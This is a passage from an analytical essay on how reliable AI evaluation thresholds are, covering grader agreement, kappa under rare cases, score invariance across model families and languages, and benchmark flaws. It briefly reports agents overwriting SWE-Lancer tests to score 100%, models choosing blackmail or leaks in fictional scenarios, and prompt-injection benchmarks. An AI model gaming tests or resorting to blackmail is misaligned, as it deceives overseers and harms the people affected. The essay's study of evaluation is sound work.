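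Caban writes that he derives the tiers, but he takes the lowest from Krippendorff and labels the other two as proposals, with no calculation for either. He is more explicit about the basis for a separate minimum of 0.70, which applies to how closely an agent's results with simulated users should match its results with real ones. He calls that value a "round-number convention" set just above 0.67, and says the evidence supports the direction of the increase but not its size. The same seems true of the 0.70 for safety scoring. None of the three tiers comes from data on wrong decisions, though it is sensible to ask for more consistent grading when more depends on it.

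It is also unclear what the top tier would exclude. Caban cites Gurram's study of AI agents that use software tools, in which two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A single language model, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the human grading at 0.567, a panel of three models at 0.432, and a simple text-matching rule at 0.049. A minimum of 0.80 would have admitted the human annotators and excluded every automated grader. Current models may well do better than GPT-4o-mini, but a kappa of 0.567 does not show whether the grader's mistakes would have changed any conclusion about the agents.

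Caban warns that his thresholds may become "compliance checkboxes", since a sufficient alpha is only a minimum condition for interpreting a score. An evaluator who needs an alpha of 0.80 can reach it without improving the grading. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, lists practices that inflate agreement, such as choosing coders who know each other well, training them without documenting the training, and letting them settle doubts by consensus.

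A rule would also have to specify whether the reliability estimate or the lower end of its confidence interval must reach 0.80. *Using Confidence Intervals for Assessing Reliability of Real Tests* (2019) examined 1,024 reliability estimates for 116 tests. Taking 90% confidence intervals into account lowered about 20% of the original quality ratings.

### The survey behind the proposal

Caban's case that the field needs such minimums rests largely on his survey of 55 papers. He chose them deliberately to cover nine topics, including one group of benchmarks that he expected to report no agreement, so the proportions below apply only to his sample. He found no measure of agreement in 26 papers. Another 11 used a coefficient that didn't fit the design, for instance by counting a one-point disagreement on a five-point scale as no better than a four-point one. Five reported only raw percent agreement,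 and two chose a suitable coefficient but omitted the threshold or rationale needed to interpret it. The other 11 met his standard.

He describes the 26 as the papers with no chance-corrected statistic. His table supports a count of 31 of 55 (56%), because the five papers with raw percentages don't correct for chance either.

To check his coding, Caban had three language models (from NVIDIA, Google and Alibaba) code the full text of every paper five times, and counted himself as the fourth rater. The raters agreed well on which statistic a paper reported, with an alpha of 0.834. They agreed less on whether the paper's use of it was sound, with an alpha of 0.536, below even his minimum for exploratory work. Merging the answers into "sound" and "unsound" raised it only to 0.549. The four raters' estimates of the share of unsound papers ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, and Caban's own was 80%. He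 therefore reports the 80% with that range and bases his argument on the 26 papers.

The first question was easier because its answer is printed in the paper, whereas the second requires judging whether the study's design meets the statistic's assumptions. Even the higher figure needs some caution, since 8 to 10% of the quotations the models offered as evidence didn't appear in the papers. A regulator that required "an appropriate agreement statistic" would probably have the same difficulty, because its assessors could easily check that a report contained a statistic but might disagree about whether it was appropriate.

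### A bound across three layers

Grading is only one of three places where Caban thinks an evaluation of AI agents can go wrong. The tasks may misrepresent the ability in question, and simulated users may behave unlike real ones. He gives each layer a validity between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how closely the tasks match those the evaluator meant to cover, V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real users, and V₃ is how well the grading agrees with an independent reference. An evaluation that loses 30%, 20% and 25% at these three layers keeps at most 0.42 of its validity (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). At 0.50 or below, Caban would not use the scores for consequential decisions without independent validation. At 0.30 or below, he would redesign the evaluation before anyone made a claim about deployment.

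He doesn't derive either cut-off. Three layers at 0.80 multiply to 0.51 and three at 0.67 multiply to 0.30, so the cut-offs may come from applying his top and bottom tiers to all three layers, though he doesn't say so. He acknowledges that the bound is a conceptual model, not a theorem. The model assumes that the layers fail independently. It also treats three quite different quantities as shares of one signal, but an agreement of 0.80 between graders doesn't mean that 80% of the signal has survived.

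Caban can't compute the bound for any of the benchmarks he examines. Three of them, τ-bench (customer service), OSWorld (computer use) and SWE-bench (software repair), use a fixed rule as the grader. SWE-bench, for example, runs a set of tests on the agent's code. With no second grader, V₃ is undefined as a measure of agreement between raters. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, uses a language model to grade some tasks, but nobody has published a comparison of that grader with people, and Caban doesn't guess at the result.

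Researchers could estimate V₃ by having people grade a sample of the same results and measuring their agreement with the rule. For τ-bench, however, even a perfect grader (V₃ = 1) leaves the bound on opposite sides of the 0.50 cut-off for speakers of two dialects. Caban's estimates give 0.62 × 0.88 = 0.546 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.62 × 0.80 = 0.496 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. These inputs are rough, since the 0.62 comes from a flaw in the benchmark's airline tasks and the other two figures come from its retail tasks.

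### How rare cases change kappa

Suppose two graders read transcripts and flag dangerous behaviour. Each is right 90% of the time on both dangerous and harmless transcripts, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), regardless of what share of the transcripts is dangerous.

If 500 of 1,000 transcripts are dangerous, each grader correctly flags 450 of them and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. With 500 flags each, the graders would agree by chance on 50% of transcripts. They actually agree on 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. If only 50 transcripts are dangerous, each grader correctly flags 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The graders still agree on 82% of transcripts, but with 140 flags each they would agree by chance on 75.9% (0.14² + 0.86²), so kappa falls to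 about 0.25.

In general, for a share π of dangerous transcripts and an accuracy *a* on both classes, each grader flags a share *q* = π*a* + (1 − π)(1 − *a*), and

κ = π(1 − π)(2*a* − 1)² / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

The formula also gives the accuracy that two such graders need for a kappa of 0.80:

| Share of dangerous transcripts | Kappa at 90% accuracy | Accuracy needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 94.7% |
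| 20% | 0.53 | 96.4% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 0.07 | 99.8% |

Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, complained that language researchers had largely neglected this effect. The low kappa reflects real problems with the graders' flags. When 5% of transcripts are dangerous, 95 of each grader's 140 flags are wrong, and the second grader confirms only 50 of the first grader's 140. Either grader alone would report dangerous behaviour in 14% of transcripts. But the graders are exactly as skilled as they were on the balanced set, so kappa can't be used to compare skill across tasks.

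Real studies show the same pattern. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), pairs of raters agreed 83 to 100% of the time on whether the recommended follow-up was appropriate, but the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between cases, was 0.33. Raters answered "yes" nearly every time to several such yes-or-no questions, which left little variation to explain.

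*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) has a more extreme case. Four raters scored how far each language model had progressed towards recognising that a user was delusional. Alpha was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but below zero for four models that never left the lowest stage, even though the raters agreed most about those four. A rule requiring an alpha of 0.80 for every model would have rejected the ratings for those four.

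One possible fix is a version of kappa that adjusts for prevalence, which the child welfare study reports next to ordinary kappa. The adjustment removes the effect of rarity, but also much of the protection against chance agreement. With two classes, it sets chance agreement at 50%, so it gives 0.64 for both sets of 1,000 transcripts. It also gives 0.64 for the two restaurant inspectors who each pass 90% of restaurants at random, because they too agree 82% of the time.

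A single minimum of 0.80 therefore requires very different accuracy on different tasks. Each grader can get 5.3% of cases wrong if half the cases are dangerous, but only 1.1% if 5% are. Nobody chose this ratio, though a regulator might want stricter grading of rare dangers. The minimum also gives evaluators an incentive to check agreement on an unrepresentative sample. Graders who are right 95% of the time reach 0.81 if half the sample is dangerous, but only 0.45 if 5% is.

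The choice of unit has a similar effect. Carletta noted that the same judgements about where a dialogue changes topic would give different kappas depending on whether the researcher counted possible boundaries between clauses or between words. For an AI agent, the equivalent choice is whether to grade each step or the whole task.

Other fields require reliability without setting a universal threshold. Draft guidance from the US National Quality Forum's *Acceptable Reliability Thresholds* (2021) makes reliability a "must-pass" criterion for measures of healthcare quality but says that a single threshold "is not possible". AI evaluators could similarly set maximum rates of missed and false flags on cases with known answers, and report kappa with the share of positive cases.

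### Three psychiatrists

That approach needs known answers, which some subjects may not have. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm.

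The ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. Across all factors it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. Disagreement was among the widest on responses about suicidal thoughts, where scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points, and was narrowest on responses about ADHD, at 0.46.

Caban takes this as a sign that the construct is underspecified. He would define more carefully what the psychiatrists were supposed to rate rather than lower the threshold. Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists understood the task but held different, defensible views of good care. One put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. As one of them put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Further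 discussion might produce agreement, but Jafari and colleagues suspect that agreement would reflect conformity.

The scores for boundaries partly support each reading. One psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2.

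A better rubric could split these standards into two yes-or-no questions, whether the response states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. Raters would probably agree on both, as Caban's raters did on which statistic a paper reported. The delusions study supports this, since its four raters reached an alpha of 0.761 on the defined stages of recognition but only 0.492 on a separate rating of the models' interpretation. So Caban is probably right that some of the disagreement would disappear.

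But the two questions don't settle whether a response that suggests help without the reminder is good enough. The rubric's writer has to decide that, and the disagreement no longer shows up in the ratings. For a binding rule that may be an improvement, because people can see the decision and object to it. Judgements about suicide risk are harder to break down like this. The psychiatrists said that the same response might help one person and harm another, and they had to imagine who was reading it.

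The study can't fully separate the two explanations. It had only three raters, all trained in the United States, and each rated every response once, so it's unknown how consistent each psychiatrist's own scores would have been. A follow-up could give new psychiatrists a more precise rubric and no chance to discuss it. A sharp rise in agreement would favour Caban's reading, while the same divisions would favour Jafari and colleagues' if each psychiatrist was consistent when rating the responses again. Replacing the psychiatrists with language models doesn't avoid the problem. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, a 2025 benchmark study, found poor reliability among its model judges on safety and relevance, with ICCs for absolute agreement of 0.12 to 0.28.

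An evaluator could also get these ratings past a threshold by averaging them. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525. By the Spearman-Brown formula for pooled ratings, eleven psychiatrists who disagreed just as much would reach 0.80. Reaching 0.80 on boundaries would take 42. The average would be stable, but it might not match any psychiatrist's view of a good response. A rule would therefore have to specify whether its minimum applies to one rater or to the average of a panel. Jafari and colleagues would rather have raters declare their clinical approach in advance, keep the scores separate, and treat wide disagreement as a reason for human review.

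### An experiment on the 0.80 tier

Researchers can test the top tier's claim wherever they can establish the right answer without graders. In computer security, for example, they can run an attack program an AI agent wrote and see whether it works. They could collect such programs from a few dozen models, record which programs work, and hide the results from the graders.

Many panels would then grade the same material independently, with only written instructions. Some would consist of security specialists, some of novices, some of language models from one company and some of models from several. The researchers would calculate each panel's alpha and use its grades to decide which models to release, for instance by blocking any model whose attacks appear to work more than 10% of the time. They would then check these decisions against the hidden results to see which were wrong.

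The researchers should write down beforehand what would count as success. They might predict that panels with an alpha of at least 0.80 release at most 2% of the models that should be blocked and block at most 10% of the rest. They might also predict that panels between 0.70 and 0.80 do clearly worse. They would vary the share of working attacks from 50% down to 5%, compare 0.80 with other minimums and with direct limits on error rates, and repeat the test on held-out models and tasks.

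Measuring reliability on rare cases takes a large sample. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, from ATLAS.ti, which makes software for coding texts, advises using enough material to expect at least five chance agreements on each code. If two graders each flag 5% of cases, they will both flag the same case by chance 0.25% of the time, so expecting five such agreements requires 2,000 cases.

If wrong decisions became steadily rarer as alpha rose, with no marked change near 0.80, the threshold would be a choice about how much error to accept, and policymakers could debate it on those terms. If the error rate at 0.80 depended heavily on how rare the attacks were, as the arithmetic suggests, separate limits on missed attacks and false flags would probably work better. The panels of models from a single company are the hardest test, because models with the same blind spot could agree almost perfectly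 and all miss the same attack. Raising the minimum to 0.90 wouldn't help with that.

The psychiatrists' ratings can't be checked against hidden results, but researchers could test whether a second panel, given the same written instructions, would approve and reject the same systems.

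## Whether a score means the same thing across models and tasks

Even if every grader agrees on every answer, a single threshold can treat two equally capable models differently. Anyone who sets a pass mark of 60% assumes that 60% reflects the same ability regardless of which company trained the model, what language the questions are in and what software runs the test. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance, which means that systems of equal ability get equal expected scores, whatever group they belong to. Researchers on international school tests such as PISA check for it when they translate questions, because translation can make a question harder.

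### Comparing models of equal ability

The usual tool is item response theory, which gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question (an "item") correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, and *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same *a*. A more complex version adds a term for guessing.

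Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for one model family and 1 for another, perhaps because it resembles questions in the first family's training data. Take a model from each family, both with an ability of 0, and let *a* be 1. The first model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the second has a 27% chance, or 1 / (1 + *e*). This is called differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly. If 20 items in a test of 100 have this same difference, the second model's expected score is 4.6 points lower. On a test of dangerous capabilities, that could be enough for the first model to trigger safeguards and the second not to.

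To check whether one threshold can serve several families, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Record every model's result on every item, not just its total.
2. Choose "anchor" items that seem to behave the same way for every family, and use them to estimate each model's ability.
3. On each remaining item, compare models that have the same estimated ability but come from different families.
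4. Rescore the models without the items that behave differently, and see whether any model changes sides of the threshold.
5. Repeat the check on families that played no part in choosing the items.

Choosing anchors involves an assumption that the test results can't verify. The formula depends only on the difference between θ and *b*, so if every item were one unit harder for one family, the results would look exactly as if that family were one unit less able. The method can find items that behave differently from the rest, but finding a bias that all the items share requires evidence from outside the test.

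Most published results give only total scores, so they don't allow even the first step. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents an archive of 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models. One of its examples is a set of simple deduction problems, such as working out what Emily is afraid of if Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. When the researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right, items with the answer "sheep" formed one group, nearly all those with "wolf" formed another, and the third was mostly "mouse" and "cat" items. The scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to name.

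### Different families and different languages

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) ran a similar check on five families of open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) using five established benchmarks. They split the models into two halves, keeping each uploader's models together. They used one half to find the items on which equally able models from different families differed least, then rescored the other half on those items.

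The overall rankings barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95, but many close comparisons reversed. On four of the benchmarks, 31 to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Random subsets with the same length and mix of topics typically reversed 11 to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the chosen items reversed no more of these pairs than random ones did. No family gained consistently across benchmarks.

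This suggests that a model's family matters mostly when its score is close to the threshold. It doesn't show that the shorter tests are fairer, because a family might do better on some items through a real skill that the estimate of ability missed. Zheng and Yang say they can't rule this out. Before removing those items, someone would have to decide whether the test is meant to measure that skill.

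In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard asked whether items keep their properties in translation. They gave 102 models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 exam questions from many subjects in seven languages. They estimated the items' difficulty, discrimination and guessing separately for each language.

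Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, with an average rank correlation across language pairs of 0.50 for the maths problems and 0.52 for the exam questions. On the maths problems, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discrimination hardly carried over, with a correlation of about 0.10, and guessing was in between, at about 0.35.

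To see whether particular items were responsible, Dhar and colleagues used the most stable quarter of the items as anchors and compared each of the others with its English version. After allowing for the overall difficulty of each language, 48% of the remaining maths problems and 32% of the remaining exam questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. The average shift among the affected items was equivalent to a change of about 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. If the anchors count as unaffected, the shares for the whole test are about 36% and 24%.

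Model rankings were again more consistent across languages than item difficulty. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the items by their difficulty in one language, then ranked models whose results had not been used to choose them. The rankings correlated with those from the full test in another language at 0.95 for maths and 0.88 for the exam questions. That is encouraging for leaderboards, but a threshold depends on the scores themselves. If every model scored 15 points lower in Swahili than in English, the ranking would be identical, but a model with 70% in English would score 55% in Swahili and miss a 60% pass mark. For dangerous capabilities, it would make sense to use the language in which the model does best, since an attacker could do the same. All the models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the largest models.

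AI agents' scores also depend on the "scaffold", the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which one model's score on a software-repair benchmark varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on the scaffold, and work by Ndzomga in which changing the scaffold changed scores but preserved rankings. A threshold for agents therefore has to specify either the scaffold or that the best result from several scaffolds will count.

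### Scores that take no ability

Item response theory assumes that passing an item requires some ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. It checked them for *task validity*, meaning that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and *outcome validity*, meaning that the grading recognises success if and only if it occurs. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

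The best-known example is τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow customers to change. The agent should refuse, and the benchmark counts the task as passed if the booking database stays the same. An agent that does nothing at all therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. (This is the flaw behind the figure of 0.62 in Caban's calculation for τ-bench.)

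The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks using one scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but at least seven of the others scored below the do-nothing agent, including GPT-5 at 30% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. These models are clearly more capable than an agent that does nothing, but when they try to help, they can wrongly change the database, which the do-nothing agent never does. A threshold of 35% on this test would have classed the do-nothing agent as more capable than GPT-5.

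On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated success by about 31 percentage points because its checks varied too little. OSWorld understated one leading agent's score on browser tasks by 28 points because websites had changed since its release, breaking 13 of the 46 tasks. A regulator can't correct for these errors by moving the threshold, because their size and direction vary by benchmark and agent.

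Some of the flaws are easy to fix once found. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites, counted one kind of attack as successful whenever a "sleep" command appeared in the database log, even if the command had not run. Correcting this and a second fault lowered the overestimate by 33 percentage points.

### What agent-safety benchmarks measure

Safety scores can have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) audited four benchmarks that developers might use to compare the safety of agents. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The audit covered up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025.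 Only 18 completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and only five completed AgentDojo.

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time, and a share π of the records is unsafe. It flags every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. It also flags everything else, so its precision is just π. Substituting these values gives

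F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would be only 0.5 for labelling every record unsafe.

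One F1 threshold can't serve tests with different shares of unsafe records. A model that answers "unsafe" every time gets an F1 score of 0.33 if 20% of the records are unsafe and 0.89 if 80% are. With a minimum of 0.70, it would fail the first test but pass the second.

Wang and colleagues also compared the safety scores with general capability, which they measured with two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. On R-Judge the result depended on the metric:

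| R-Judge metric | Rank correlation with MMLU | Rank correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity (share of safe records labelled safe) | 0.16 | 0.07 |

So a developer could raise its F1 score largely by training a more knowledgeable model, and might then report this as progress on safety.

The benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst specificity on R-Judge, where it labelled 96% of the safe records unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so weak models may look safe partly because they are incompetent. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. But a rule that required "a passing score on an agent-safety benchmark" would let each company pick the benchmark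 that suited its model.

Some evidence suggests that a score can carry over to a similar test. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with refusing harmful requests on a separate test whose prompts were written to get around a model's safety training. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this result does not support a claim about safety in general. None of the three widely completed benchmarks showed a detectable link with success at ordinary customer-service tasks after adjustment for knowledge. However, with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

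### Items, prompts, judges and runs

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much a score depends on the evaluator's choice of questions, prompt wording and AI judge, and how much it varies from run to run. An evaluator runs every question several times with every combination of prompt wording and judge. A statistical model then divides the variance in scores among these sources.

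In a simplified form that leaves out a few smaller terms, the variance of an average score over *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* judges and *R* runs is

σ²(items)/*N* + σ²(prompts)/*V* + σ²(items × judges)/(*NM*) + σ²(prompts × judges)/(*VM*) + σ²(runs)/(*NVMR*)

The items × judges term covers judges who disagree about particular items, and the prompts × judges term covers wordings that affect some judges more than others. Adding items shrinks only the terms with *N* in the denominator. The two prompt terms depend on the number of wordings, so adding items doesn't change them. The formula has no term for a judge's overall strictness, which shifts the whole average. Adding items makes that average more precise but doesn't remove the shift.

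Suppose that results have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between items and 3 points between wordings, and ignore the other terms. With 100 items and one wording, the standard error is √(40²/100 + 3²) = 5 points. With 10,000 items and one wording, it is still just over 3 points, but an evaluator who considered only the variation between items would report 0.4 points. Using nine wordings with the 10,000 items would reduce the true standard error to about 1.1 points.

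Messing tried the method on a safety benchmark, with three AI judges grading 141 responses under five wordings, three temperature settings (which control how random a model's output is) and eight runs. This took 50,760 calls to the judges and cost about $12. Disagreement between judges about particular items made up 44% of the variance, and wording and temperature less than 5% each. The 44% is a rough estimate, since it was 87% under a different statistical model, but this disagreement was the largest source of variance in both. More items would have helped here, since doubling them would have cut the variance by 39%. Using one judge instead of three would have roughly doubled the variance. Confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 80% of the time when they left out these sources of variance, and 93% when they included them.

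If a rule lets a company test with only one wording and one judge, the company can try several setups and report the best score. In Messing's simulation, choosing the best of ten setups raised a score by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and averaging over five wordings and three judges cut this advantage by 46%. A company that wanted to stay below a danger threshold could instead report its lowest score. Averaging reduces the random variation a company can exploit, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share.

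Messing estimates that an initial test with 30 items, two wordings and three runs, costing less than a dollar, is enough to identify the largest source of variance. A regulator could reasonably ask for this test before setting a threshold on any score that an AI judge produces.

### A test on new families and new tasks

Holding out a random selection of models is a weak test, because close relatives of those models remain in the data. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used a few benchmark scores to predict a model's other scores. In most of its data sets, the predictions were worse when the researchers held out a whole family of models than when they held out a random selection. Accuracy also varied a lot between families. On a benchmark of text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, the predictions explained 87% of the variance in scores for one held-out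 family and 32% for another.

Suppose a regulator proposes that any model scoring at least 60% on a set of hacking tasks should count as able to break into a company's network without human help. A test of this threshold could have six steps:

1. Publish the wordings, scaffold, judges and grading rules, and say how many errors would count as failure.
2. Run agents that do nothing, always give the same answer or tamper with the grading. If any of them scores well, repair the tasks first.
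3. Group the models by developer and ancestry, so that a model someone has adapted from Llama counts as Llama. Set aside several whole groups, including some of the newest models.
4. Set aside whole types of task as well, such as all attacks on web applications.
5. Choose the threshold using only the remaining models and tasks.
6. Have a separate team find out which models can break into a realistic copy of a company network, and compare the results with the threshold's verdicts.

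The held-out tasks may be easier or harder than the others, so a score of 60% on them might not represent the same ability. Once the threshold is fixed, running the models from step 5 on the held-out tasks too can put both sets on one scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this linking is easier with AI than with people, because every model can answer every item.

The pattern of errors would help to show what was wrong:

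| The threshold fails on | Likely problem | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| New families, familiar tasks | Some items favour the families used to set it | Replace those items |
| Familiar families, new tasks | The score reflects a narrower skill than the rule assumes | Add types of task, or narrow the rule |
| Only new families on new tasks | Families have different strengths | Limit the rule to the families and tasks tested |

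Research so far covers only part of this design. For example, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses one set of models to choose the most informative items from eight safety benchmarks and a separate set to check the choice. But it mainly checks whether the short test reproduces the score on the full benchmark. That can show that the short test is as good as the full benchmark, but not whether either identifies dangerous models. The sixth step, which supplies the criterion for judging that, is the difficult and expensive one.

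### Few models, close relatives and short lives

School tests have thousands of test-takers, while an AI benchmark may have only a few dozen models. *Model or Scaffold?* repeats a warning from Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item properties well. Small panels can also produce patterns that aren't real. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety in their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

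Simple methods work better with small samples. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) held out 10% of its results and compared how well several item response models predicted them. The simplest model, which used only item difficulty, did best in three of four categories. Similarly, Dhar and colleagues found that choosing exam questions by difficulty alone carried over to other languages better than the most complex method (0.88 against 0.73).

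Some checks need few or no models. The score for always answering "unsafe" can be calculated without running a model, and the do-nothing agent doesn't use one. Messing's method needs many items and runs but can work with a single model. A small panel of models can also refute a threshold, though it can't establish one.

The models are also related, so a large panel can contain less information than its size suggests. Zheng and Yang had up to 5,000 models per benchmark, but from only five families. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the correlation was 0.02, but leaving out one developer at a time produced values from −0.22 to 0.39. Evaluators should therefore count families rather than models. Even if a threshold worked for all ten held-out families, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and that assumes the ten are a fair sample of future families. Closely related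 models are still useful for testing whether a threshold keeps working after someone fine-tunes a model.

The rapid replacement of models is the most serious of these problems, because a rule will apply mainly to models that don't exist yet. In Wang and colleagues' original panel, more knowledgeable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when they extended the panel to 40 models, although the uncertainty was large enough that the relationship may not have changed. Test questions also become less useful as models improve. Many questions in MMLU-Pro, which its designers meant to be harder than MMLU, were already very easy for models released after June 2024.

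*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that the difficulty and discrimination of MMLU-Pro's items stayed fairly stable when its researchers left out each developer's models in turn from a pool of 122. Evaluators can also keep old and new tests on one scale by running old open models on the new items. Exam boards lack this advantage because pupils learn between exams, while a stored model stays the same. Evaluators can't rerun a closed model once its developer has withdrawn it, which is a reason for regulators to ask for continued access.

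### Consequences for the three views

These results support testing scores before making them binding. Scoring an agent that does nothing, scoring a constant answer and running a small pilot all take little effort, and they would have exposed several of the worst faults described here. It is hard to see a good reason to make any score binding without these checks. A full test on held-out families is much more demanding. Governments that waited for one able to rule out even a 10% failure rate would need about 30 independent families, which may be more than exist at the frontier.

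Rankings hold up well enough that the strongest models will usually still come out on top, which gives some support to people who would set thresholds now. Stable rankings are enough if a score only decides which models must register or get a closer look. The common minimums that Anterola and colleagues propose would also need a shared way of measuring that fixes the scaffold, the prompts and the judges. A process rule of the kind that Casper and colleagues favour could also require companies to give the regulator item-level results.

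Evidence that scores depend on the family, language, scaffold and metric favours judging each case separately. But assessors would still rely on the same scores, and leaving out the threshold doesn't fix a faulty benchmark. An assessor who sees only one metric could also reach a very different conclusion depending on which one it is, and Article 15 of the AI Act leaves that choice to providers. On R-Judge, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest specificity of any model, 0.97, but its F1 of 0.702 was barely above the score for answering "unsafe" every time.

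## Where to draw the line and how to estimate its errors

A test can measure the same ability in every model and still have its pass mark in the wrong place. People who examine doctors and schoolchildren have established methods for choosing a pass mark, a process they call standard setting. These methods let examiners explain how they arrived at a pass mark, but another panel might choose a different one. Most of the methods also don't account for how serious each kind of mistake is.

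### How examiners set a pass mark

Medical examiners often use the Angoff method. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, the exams that use it include Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* describes three stages:

1. The judges describe a "borderline" student, who only just deserves to pass.
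2. Working alone, each judge estimates the score this student would get on each item, from 0 to 100%.
3. The organisers average the judges' estimates for each item and for the whole test. Judges who differ by more than 30% have to justify their estimates until they reach consensus.

If the averages on an invented test of four questions are 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%, the pass mark is 65%.

An Angoff cut score depends heavily on how the judges picture the borderline student. *Angoff anchor statements* criticizes the usual practice of guiding judges only by telling them to imagine a "minimally acceptable candidate". Larger panels give steadier averages. A simulation in *Insights into the Angoff method* suggests about 15 judges for a test of 80 or more items, and at least 20 for a test of fewer than 15 items.

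Larger panels don't correct a mistake that most judges share. Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues (2018) found in *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* that judges expected borderline students to do better on hard questions, and worse on easy ones, than students in general actually did. The low estimates on easy questions may have been partly right, since borderline students should do worse than average, but that can't explain the high estimates on hard questions.

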